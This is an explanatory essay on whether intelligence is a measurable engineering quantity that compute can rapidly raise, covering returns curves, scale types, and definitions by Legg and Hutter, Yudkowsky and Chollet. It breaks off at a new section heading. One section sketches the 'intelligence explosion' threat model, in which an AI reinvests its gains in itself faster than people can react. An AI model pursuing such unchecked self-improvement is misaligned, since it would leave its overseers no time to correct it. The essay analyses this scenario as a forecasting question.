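# Is intelligence an ordinary engineering quantity, and would more compute raise it quickly?

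## What the claim says and what would test it

In the long debate over how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) could become far more capable, one influential view treats intelligence as an ordinary engineering quantity, like the thrust of an engine. On this view, people can study intelligence, measure it and build more of it, and a modest increase in computing power or one good algorithmic idea could raise it a great deal in a short time. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic version of the argument in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast Good's argument as a question about the return on investment, meaning how much more mental work a mind can do when it is given more computing power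 or better algorithms.

### Four statements in one

The position combines four statements:

1. Intelligence is a natural phenomenon and not a mystery.
2. People can measure it.
3. Engineering inputs, such as computing power and better algorithms, raise it.
4. Modest inputs raise it a lot, and soon.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, on the companion site for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that intelligence is a natural phenomenon "like any other". That alone doesn't show that engineers can increase it. The tides are natural too, and harbour authorities measure them to the centimetre, but nobody can make the Moon pull harder. Engineers can also increase a quantity that nobody can yet measure. People built bigger fires, for example, long before anyone had a thermometer.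 Recent AI is somewhat similar, since on Yudkowsky and Soares's account the field has advanced by finding ways to "grow" AI systems, not by understanding intelligence better.

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares, including the computer scientist Ernest Davis, object that talk of superintelligence treats intelligence as a one-dimensional fluid, as if more research simply produced more of it. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, also on the companion site, the two writers agree that intelligence is not a simple scalar (a quantity that a single number captures). They add that more hardware will not always produce a smarter AI, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks. They still expect a large gap to open between AI and humans, because animal intelligence is not a single number either, yet humans far surpass chimpanzees.

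One AI system can be more capable than another even if there is no single scale of capability. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, warns that such a scale might not exist, because a system may excel at some tasks and lag at others. But if one system beats another at practically every task, it ranks higher under almost any weighting of the tasks, and we can say so without an agreed number. We need a number to say how far ahead it is or how fast the gap opened.

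Most of the controversy concerns the fourth statement, which a person can reject while accepting the other three. Yudkowsky described such a position, which he does not hold, and called it the "intelligence fizzle". In this scenario, engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, which must be physically possible because von Neumann existed. But performance grows only with the logarithm of computing power, and scientists have already made the easy discoveries, so millions of artificial von Neumanns accomplish only slightly more than one. The machines do not repay their cost, and life goes on mostly as before.

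### What goes in

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. A processor that performs 2.4 billion FLOP a second performs about 8.6 trillion in an hour.

Developers use training compute once, to produce a model. The finished model uses test-time compute each time it answers. A language model that writes 10,000 words of reasoning before it replies uses very roughly a hundred times the test-time compute of the same model writing 100 words, while the training compute is the same for both answers.

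Algorithmic efficiency means how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the performance of an older one. Yudkowsky gives an example from chess, where players carry an Elo rating and the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion. On those figures the newer program played much better on about a fifth of the compute, so the saving at equal strength was larger than fivefold. (The comparison is rough. Deep Blue also searched with custom chess chips, whose work this kind of count leaves out.)

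### What comes out, and on what kind of scale

Compute has a good unit, but capability is harder to measure, and what we can say about it depends on the type of scale. Stevens (1946) gives the standard classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, records only which mineral scratches which. Perrier adds the example of AI leaderboards, where a reader learns that model A is better than model B "but not by how much". An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, also gives meaningful differences. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, so "twice as much" makes sense. Length, mass, training time and energy consumption are all measured on ratio scales.

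Temperature shows how easily the types get mixed up. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In kelvin, which starts from absolute zero, the temperatures are about 333 and 303, so the hotter object is about 10% hotter. In Fahrenheit they are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. Only the kelvin ratio describes the objects, because the other two depend on where someone chose to put the zero.

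Stevens's test for identifying a scale's type was to change the numbers and see whether the scale still serves its purpose. If adding a constant to every value does no harm, it is not a ratio scale. If squaring or cubing every value does no harm, it is not even an interval scale. He placed intelligence fairly low among scale types, writing that psychologists usefully assess it "on ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales" and have no need to define zero intelligence.

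*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services. To do this, it derives a capability score for AI models from the pattern of their results across many benchmarks (standard tests). It notes that the score's zero point and unit are arbitrary. This doesn't harm the price index, but it means the score can't be used to say that one model is "twice as capable" as another.

Better methods may change this. The Mohs scratch test only ranks minerals, but later tests by Brinell, Vickers and Knoop put hardness on a ratio scale, as the encyclopedia's *Notes to Measurement in Science* record. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) looks for a comparable step in AI. It uses one language model as a reference machine to set the difficulty of test items, then estimates the abilities of twelve other models. If the result is a ratio scale, changing the reference machine should multiply all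 the abilities by the same factor and add no offset, as converting kelvin to rankine does. The paper offers this as a side check, not as a research question. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes basing the unit on people instead, so that a model's level on a capability stands for a proportion of the whole human distribution.

### Three shapes of returns curve

A returns curve relates inputs such as compute, research effort or brain tissue to the capability they produce. On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in input adds the same amount of capability, while on a power law it multiplies capability by the same factor. A threshold effect is a large change in results that follows from a small, smooth change in an underlying quantity.

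Imagine three programs that prove theorems. Each proves 100 theorems on today's compute, and each then gets ten times as much.

- The logarithmic program gains 10 theorems per tenfold increase: 100 + 10 × log₁₀(C), where C is compute as a multiple of today's.
- The power-law program doubles its output per tenfold increase: 100 × C^0.3, near enough.
- The threshold program builds on its own results. Each theorem leads, on average, to k new ones in the next round. While k is below 1 the process dies out, and one starting theorem yields 1/(1 − k) theorems in all. Each tenfold increase in compute raises k by 0.02.

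| Compute | Logarithmic | Power law | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of today's | 90 | 50 | 33 (k = 0.97) |
| Today's | 100 | 100 | 100 (k = 0.99) |
| Ten times today's | 110 | 200 | over 14,000 after 500 rounds, and still growing (k = 1.01) |

The same tenfold increase brings a small gain in one column, a steady gain in another and a sudden gain in the third. In the threshold column, k rose by 0.02 both times, but only the second rise took it above 1. Someone who saw only the first two rows would have had little reason to expect the third, because a rise from 33 to 100 looks like a power law somewhat steeper than the one in the next column.

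The arithmetic in that column also applies to nuclear fission, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to explain threshold effects in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one further neutron, and keeps growing if each leads to more than one. A little extra uranium is enough to move a pile from the first state to the second. This shows that a smooth change in inputs can produce an abrupt change in results. It does not establish whether AI has such a threshold, and Yudkowsky said in his 2013 paper that he did not intend to argue by analogy.

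His paper also lists real processes whose returns on investment followed different curves. Intel spent exponentially growing sums on successive generations of processors and got exponentially growing speed, which doubled faster than the spending. In science, on what he calls a cynical reading, exponentially growing investment has produced a roughly constant amount of progress each year. He concludes that no single law of returns covers all the cases, and that collecting historical examples of one's favourite curve proves nothing about AI.

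### "Rapid" needs a unit

The three programs were easy to tell apart because anyone can count theorems. If someone reported the logarithm of the count instead, the power-law program's record of 50, 100 and 200 would become 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3, which is a logarithmic curve. The program would have proved the same theorems, but its reported score would rise by 0.3 each time instead of doubling.

Claims about actual AI systems have the same ambiguity. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Taken alone, that is the curve of the intelligence fizzle. But as PC Gamer reported, he also claimed that the economic and social value of linear gains in intelligence is super-exponential. Altman can therefore describe the same progress as slow when measured in intelligence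 and explosive when measured in value, but this depends on a link between the two that he asserts without measuring. Progress in task length can also be described in two ways. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured in hours of work, has grown exponentially, and Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) treats the same record as a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

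Percentage scores can also make smooth progress look sudden. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the basis of a widely used index of AI capability, models a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the difference between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If the slope of the curve is set to 1 and that difference rises in equal steps from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4, the scores are about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The two middle steps each add 38 points and the outer two each add 10, even though capability grows by the same amount at every step. A jump in a benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the model has crossed a threshold.

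In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that any non-arbitrary ordering of intelligences exists. They point out that without one on the vertical axis, "it can’t be intelligence that grows exponentially". Even an ordering would not be enough to show exponential growth, because anyone can stretch or squeeze an ordinal scale to turn one rising curve into any other.

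### Why forecasters care

The shape of the curve affects how much warning people would have before very capable systems exist. Yudkowsky describes two scenarios besides the fizzle. In the "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the economy's mental work and growth accelerates continuously, quickly by historical standards but slowly enough to give people some chance to react. In the "intelligence explosion", an AI reinvests its gains in its own software and hardware too fast for anyone to build new chip factories in between. Yudkowsky and Soares say their case for danger does not depend on speed. They care about possible thresholds because a society that waits until AI slightly outdoes humans at everything may have very little time left.

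A good theory can be used to predict a change that the trend line doesn't show. Before his team ran the first nuclear pile in Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi calculated that it would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. When the team ran it, the reaction doubled every two minutes, and they shut it down after 28 minutes. AI researchers have no comparable calculation, so they have to rely on the record of particular cases.

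### The cases and their questions

For each case it is necessary to know what people measured, in what unit, how much went in and how much came out. Each also has a question of its own:

- Vitalism and formal definitions: can anyone say what intelligence is precisely enough to measure it?
- Test scores of AI models: do results on many different tests fit one scale, and what type of scale is it?
- The evolution of the human brain: what did a brain three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's bring, and how much of the difference came from size?
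- Chess and Go programs: how much playing strength does a doubling of compute buy?
- Language models: how far does a model's error fall when training compute rises tenfold, and what does that do for its abilities?
- Algorithmic progress: how much compute does a single new idea save?
- Reasoning models: what does extra test-time compute add, and did progress speed up in 2024?
- AI systems that do AI research: do their results feed back into further progress strongly enough to push something like k above 1?

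## Is intelligence a mystery? The comparison with life, and formal definitions

We can draw a returns curve for intelligence only if the word refers to something we can study and, in some sense, add up. Some sceptics hold that science cannot explain intelligence at all. Others accept that minds are natural but think the word covers abilities with no common measure.

On the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give four reasons to think that scientists can understand intelligence: claims that something is beyond understanding have a poor record, intelligence shows regularities, current accounts of the brain have a gap that further work could fill, and researchers have already made some progress.

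### Kelvin and the vital principle

In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin said that biologists were once more accepting something beyond physical and chemical forces, and he called that unknown thing "a vital principle". This was vitalism, the belief that chemistry and physics alone could never explain living things. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as a typical mistake, in which people who find something mysterious conclude that it is mysterious in itself.

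Kelvin had less excuse than the quotation suggests, because chemists had already reproduced some of the processes attributed to a vital principle outside living things. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, without using an animal. In 1897 Eduard Buchner reported that juice pressed from yeast ferments sugar even without living cells.

This record is limited evidence, because nobody has compiled and scored a full list of claims that something can't be explained, and the solved mysteries are the ones that come to mind. Some claims of impossibility have also held up well. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. But Turing had a proof, while Kelvin was arguing only from the lack of an explanation. The history is a good reason to distrust arguments from present ignorance, but we can't use it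 to predict how long an explanation will take.

The comparison with life also suggests that intelligence may not be an engineering quantity. Biologists split the problem of explaining life into heredity, metabolism, development and so on, and solved a good deal of each, but they still have no unit for how alive an organism is. If the study of intelligence goes the same way, people will be able to explain intelligence and engineer parts of it, but there may still be no single number that measures it.

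### Handaxes, reactors and a mother's predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could have guessed that fire was explicable long before they had any chemistry, because they could light it repeatedly. Last week's lottery numbers show no such regularity. Human intelligence looks more like fire, because the genes that produced brains able to chip handaxes also produced, with little change, the brains that designed nuclear reactors. Bees, by contrast, can build hives but not dams. If neuroscientists had found that people must grow a special brain area for each new task, they would have had grounds to suspect that intelligence has no general principles.

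This is good evidence that the brain contains some general machinery for learning, since natural selection never favored the ability to design reactors. It is weaker evidence that the machinery is simple, and weaker still that engineers can easily make it more powerful. People with the same kind of brain lived without reactors for most of human history, so something other than brain design must explain when reactors appeared.

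Scientists can say a great deal about single neurons, and anyone can explain that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice, but very little in current accounts connects these two levels. Yudkowsky and Soares think there must be something to find between them, because your mother predicts your behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain do, without simulating your neurons. They also mention patients with amnesia who tell the same joke again and again, word for word, which means some stable calculation must be producing it.

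Neither example fully supports the argument. A mother has decades of data about her child and a brain much like the child's, so she may be using her own brain as the model. She could then predict the child well even if there were no short theory for a scientist to write down. The repetition of the joke rules out pure chance, but it doesn't show whether the cause is simple.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that computer science and probability theory have already solved questions about how to weigh the simplicity of a hypothesis against its fit to the evidence. They add that programmers wrote Deep Blue, the chess machine, by hand, so people understand every principle behind it. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and the theory describes an ideal reasoner that no computer can run. Researchers understand general systems such as ChatGPT far less well. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that ChatGPT could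 stay hard to understand after decades of study, and that a complete, short description of such a model might not exist.

They think intelligence is understandable in principle, but say humanity is nowhere near a mature science of it. They care whether it can be understood because such a science might let people build very capable AI safely. Their case that AI is dangerous does not depend on the answer.

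### Penrose and Dreyfus

The best-known arguments on the other side do not appeal to mystery. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human understanding involves something no computer can do. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Take any consistent set of rules, F, that a computer could follow to prove statements of ordinary arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that there is a true statement of arithmetic that F cannot prove.
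2. Suppose that F captures everything a human mathematician could ever come to know about arithmetic.
3. A mathematician who studied F and saw that it never proves anything false could also see that Gödel's statement for F is true.
4. F cannot prove that statement, so F did not capture everything after all.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in the connection between quantum theory and gravity. Unlike the vitalists, he sought a physical explanation. If he is right, intelligence is a natural phenomenon, but adding computing power cannot produce human understanding.

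Most critics attack the third step, because it requires the mathematician to *know* that F is free of error, and people are not reliable about this. Gottlob Frege trusted his own system of logic until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction in it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam added that a program matching human mathematical ability might be too long for anyone to understand, in which case nobody could see that it was sound. People may also have blind spots. In a 1962 reply to an earlier version of the argument by John Lucas, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave as an example, roughly, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can see that the sentence is true, but nobody takes this as evidence that other people's brains use a special kind of physics.

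The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a different objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), arguing that much human skill does not consist of following rules. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and the slope of the road, and usually cannot state a rule that would cover all the cases. Writing more rules doesn't help much, because each one needs a further rule about when to apply it. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described a test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan had to add up numbers read out about once a second while playing very fast chess against another master. Kaplan still held his own, so he can hardly have been reasoning through explicit rules to choose his moves.

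Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his day, whose builders tried to write down what experts know. Developers now train networks on examples instead, so nobody has to state the rules. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander recalls speech-recognition pioneer Frederick Jelinek's joke that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. A trained network still follows rules of arithmetic, but none of them is a rule about driving or chess. Turing drew this distinction in 1950, between rules that a person consults and laws that govern the person's behaviour. A machine also need not acquire a skill the way humans do. Deep Blue beat the best intuitive player alive by searching through positions with hand-written rules.

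Dreyfus's argument is an objection to one way of building intelligence, and Penrose's depends on a premise about human reliability that few logicians accept. Neither shows that engineers cannot raise performance. But saying how much they have raised it requires a definition of intelligence.

### Legg and Hutter: reward in every computable environment

The most ambitious definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI theorists Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. They condensed psychologists' definitions into one sentence, which they then expressed mathematically: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

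In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses the number of heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess. Almost any game or problem fits this format. The definition is

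Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), with the sum running over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that picks an action from the history so far. A program qualifies, and so does a person at a keyboard.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as the coin game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
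- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long string of coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

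The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with an intelligence-test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. We mark 58 as wrong only because we prefer the simpler pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in the definition.

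Suppose, to see the formula at work, that there are only two environments. In one, which we can call "alternate", the agent earns reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The other is chess. The complexities depend on the programming language in which one writes the shortest programs, so take two languages. In language A, alternate needs 2 bits and chess needs 10, which gives weights of 1/4 and 1/1,024. In language B, someone has built in chess as a basic command, and the two numbers swap. (Real values would be far larger.)

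| Agent | Reward in alternate | Reward in chess | Score in language A | Score in language B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.238 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.001 |

In language A, the simple learner scores almost nine times as high as the chess program. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. They consider this ranking correct because Deep Blue would be useless if someone changed the rules. In language B, however, with the same two agents, the chess program scores about 270 times as high as the learner.

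### What goes wrong with the universal score

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because it depends on K, and no program can find the shortest description of every environment. K can only be approximated. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test are different things. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check that completely, so they use practical tests that catch many regularities. That seems fair for a definition, but a forecaster who wants to know how far intelligence rises per tenfold increase in compute also needs a test. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to supply one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and noted that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

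The choice of language is a deeper problem. Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that switching to another language (formally, another "reference machine") changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, and expected that number to be small for reasonable machines. A small shift matters little when measuring the complexity of long strings, but the intelligence score uses complexity as an exponent, so a shift of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of reference machine.

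In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how badly the choice of weights can distort Hutter's own measure. They call their results "entirely negative". One of their constructions gives 99.9% of the weight to a single environment in which the first move determines all later rewards. One move leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, and the other to "hell", where it is always 0. Agents whose first move leads to heaven score above 0.999, and all others score below 0.001. Any particular agent can therefore be given a low score by choosing the version in which its first move leads to hell.

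This applies even to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which by construction gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. When measured on a badly chosen machine, it scores close to zero. On another, the policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Changing the machine inside AIXI can also make it perform badly. Leike and Hutter describe an AIXI that expects to receive no further reward if it ever departs from some fixed policy, so it never departs and never learns otherwise. If that policy is to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

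These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that people should regard them as unnatural. Their proofs show that nothing in the definition prevents two ordinary programming languages from ranking real AI systems in opposite orders, but not that any two would. No one has found a principled way to pick the natural machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010, using how short a program each machine needs to simulate the others, and found that the procedure never settles on an answer. Requiring a machine that is simple to describe doesn't solve the problem, because how simple a description is depends on the language it is written in.

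The weights in the score add up to at most 1, so the total weight of all environments above a given level of complexity shrinks towards zero as that level rises. In language A, playing perfect chess adds less than 0.001 to the score. An AI that already does well in simple environments could go on to master physics and engineering while Υ barely moved, so its progress would look like a fizzle whatever it did to the world. Hibbard makes a related point in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014): nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because agents that start out with knowledge of Earth do better on Earth. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether a human would outscore some learning algorithms.

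### Optimization power: counting in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a more modest measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post of October 2008. It ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then takes the fraction that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved. A smaller fraction means the target was harder to hit. The "optimization power" in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the fraction's inverse. An agent that achieves an outcome in the top 1/1,024 has exerted 10 bits, and one that achieves an outcome in the top millionth has exerted about 20.

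Suppose a librarian puts ten books in alphabetical order. Ten books can stand in 3,628,800 orders and only one is right, so the librarian scores about 21.8 bits. If we also count whether each book is upright or upside down, there are 1,024 times as many possible arrangements, and since all ten books are upright, the score rises to 31.8 bits. The librarian did the same work in both cases, so the extra 10 bits come from the choice of which outcomes to count.

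The ranking raises a similar difficulty, because a stone at the bottom of a hill has achieved something extremely improbable if we assume it preferred exactly that spot. We can usually ask people what they wanted, but we would have to infer an AI system's preferences from its behaviour, often the same behaviour we are trying to score.

In the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. A billionaire can get a bridge built without being clever. Yudkowsky replied that by intelligence he meant "efficient cross-domain optimization", not raw bits in one arbitrary domain, so a measure of it has to account for the resources used and cover many kinds of task. This answers Hanson's objection but brings back the problem of weights, because somebody has to decide which domains count, how much each counts,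 and how to add up money, time and compute.

Measured in bits, blind search has a logarithmic returns curve. Someone who tries 1,024 options at random and keeps the best will typically end up with something near the best 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits. Doubling the number of tries adds about one bit. A smarter method gets more bits from the same number of tries.

### Chollet: how efficiently a system learns

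Legg and Hutter discuss whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult as a basic point of disagreement among definitions of intelligence. The adult can do far more, but the child may learn faster. The AI researcher François Chollet firmly favours learning, and his *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. He calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". A developer can get high skill at almost any task from a system that hardly generalises, given enough built-in knowledge or practice.

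His measure therefore accounts for three things besides the skill a system reaches. *Priors* are what the system knew before it started. *Experience* is the practice or data it has had. *Generalization difficulty* is, roughly, how much the test tasks differ from what it has already met. If two systems start with the same priors and get the same practice on the same tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

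*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as a fraction, with the speed of learning on top and the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required underneath. It also notes that people can quantify these terms in different ways. The choice can change which learner counts as more efficient. Suppose two learners reach the same skill equally fast, the first using 10 units of prior knowledge and 90 of experience, and the second 60 and 10. If we add the units, the first needed 100 and the second 70, so the second is more efficient. If we count each unit of prior knowledge double, the totals become 110 and 130, and the first is more efficient. Chollet fixes the units using the same theory of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter, so his definition has the same problems with computing those programs and choosing a language.

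Large language models illustrate this difficulty, because developers train them on an enormous body of text before anyone gives them a new task. If we count that text as experience, a model learns far less efficiently than a child. We could instead count it as prior knowledge, like what evolution built into the child's brain, and then the model needs only a handful of examples to learn some new tasks. But in that case we also need a figure for what evolution gave the child, and nobody has one. Chollet avoids part of this problem by comparing AI only with humans and only on tasks that rely on similar priors.

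*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to it. Chollet put his definition into practice with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude at one class of puzzle.

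What it means for compute to "raise intelligence" depends on the definition. A new model that earns more reward than its predecessor in every environment must score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it may score lower on Chollet's if its developers needed a hundred times the data to achieve this. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about the past ten years of larger training runs but, because they define intelligence differently, disagree about whether those runs made AI far more intelligent or only more skilled.

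### One thing or many?

A more radical objection is that there is nothing to define. Hanson gave a mocking version in *The Betterness Explosion*, a blog post of June 2011. In it, someone discovers a grand theory of betterness, uses it to become better at everything, including finding ways to become better, and soon far surpasses everyone else. Nobody worries about this, because we call many unlike things "better" and there is no general theory of how to make things better. Hanson suspects that "intelligent" is a similar word, applied to mental tasks.

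Hanson's evidence comes from the history of tools. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of his exchanges with Yudkowsky, he discusses Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and his team had not become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson thinks this is because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, not just a few key ones. Yudkowsky thinks what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. That loop was slow for Engelbart's team, but Yudkowsky thinks it is what let human brains take over. One failed project cannot settle this disagreement, which is about facts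 and not only about the meaning of a word.

Ernest Davis's objection to treating intelligence as a one-dimensional fluid also raises the practical possibility that even a real gain in intelligence might bring little gain in power. On the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power.

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that humans only think they are general. As proof, he said that people "suck" at chess because they lack the memory to search through enough moves, so machines beat them easily. He had already told an audience in Paris that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized",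 as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He added that humans invented chess and the 747, even though they play chess imperfectly.

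Hassabis's theoretical point is weaker than he suggests, because a 1980s office computer is also approximately a Turing machine and nobody calls it intelligent for that reason. Systems differ in how much time, memory and data they need, and a claim about what a system could do with "enough" of each ignores those differences. His examples are more convincing. A species that evolved to hunt and gather went on to build aircraft, and any account of human specialisation has to allow for that. LeCun is right that people are poor at many tasks that are easy for computers, but this is evidence against universal ability, which Hassabis had not claimed.

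The two also disagree less about the future than their quarrel suggests. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, rejects general intelligence as a goal and instead proposes an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Calling this goal "superhuman adaptable intelligence" rather than general intelligence would do little to reassure someone who worries about very capable AI.

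In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends the word "intelligence" by comparing it with "strength". Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping things. We use one word because these abilities tend to go together, which doesn't commit anyone to a mystical essence of strength. The word fails in close cases. Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing and lose to him at weightlifting, and then there is no fact about who is stronger overall. Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he is more intelligent than Beethoven. Alexander notes that the mathematical and verbal scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, nearly as closely as the grip strengths of a person's two hands, at 0.76.

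This answers the complaint that the word is meaningless. It does not fully answer Hanson's complaint, since health, wealth and education also tend to go together and there is still no betterness lever. Strength is different because some causes, such as testosterone or steroids, act on all the muscles at once. Alexander believes that intelligence has a similar lever, in that a bigger neural network with a better design and more training data does better at a very wide range of tasks. Whether that is true of AI systems, and how much each such change improves them, has to be measured.

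Alexander also describes a "strength explosion", in which someone puts steroids in a box with a very tight lid, and anyone strong enough to open it can take them and become stronger still. He says this makes an intelligence explosion a coherent idea but does not show that one will happen. The example doesn't specify how much stronger the steroids make you or whether there is another box of steroids to open.

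## Scoring AI models on one scale

Intelligence resembles strength only if mental abilities tend to be correlated, as the grip strengths of a person's two hands are. Psychologists have measured this correlation in people for more than a century. In the past few years, researchers have applied the same methods to AI models, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now publishes a single capability score for each major model.

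### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise and fall in perfect step, and a correlation of 0 means that they are unrelated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation for people at about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of tests. Spearman attributed the pattern to a single hidden variable, g, for general intelligence.

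To extract a general factor, a researcher first expresses each score as a distance from the average on that test, so that all the tests count equally. A computer then finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component, and the share of the total variance it captures shows how well one number summarizes all the scores.

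Take three tests in which every pair correlates at 0.5. The share is (1 + 2 × 0.5)/3, or 67%. If the tests had nothing to do with one another it would still be 33%, because any one of three unrelated tests carries a third of the variation. With n tests and an average correlation of r, the share comes to roughly (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A figure for "the strength of the general factor" is therefore mostly the average correlation in another form, and it depends on how many tests there are. (Factor analysis, a close relative of this method, first sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test and divides up only the variation that the tests share. Percentages from the two methods are not interchangeable.)

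### Correlation without a common cause

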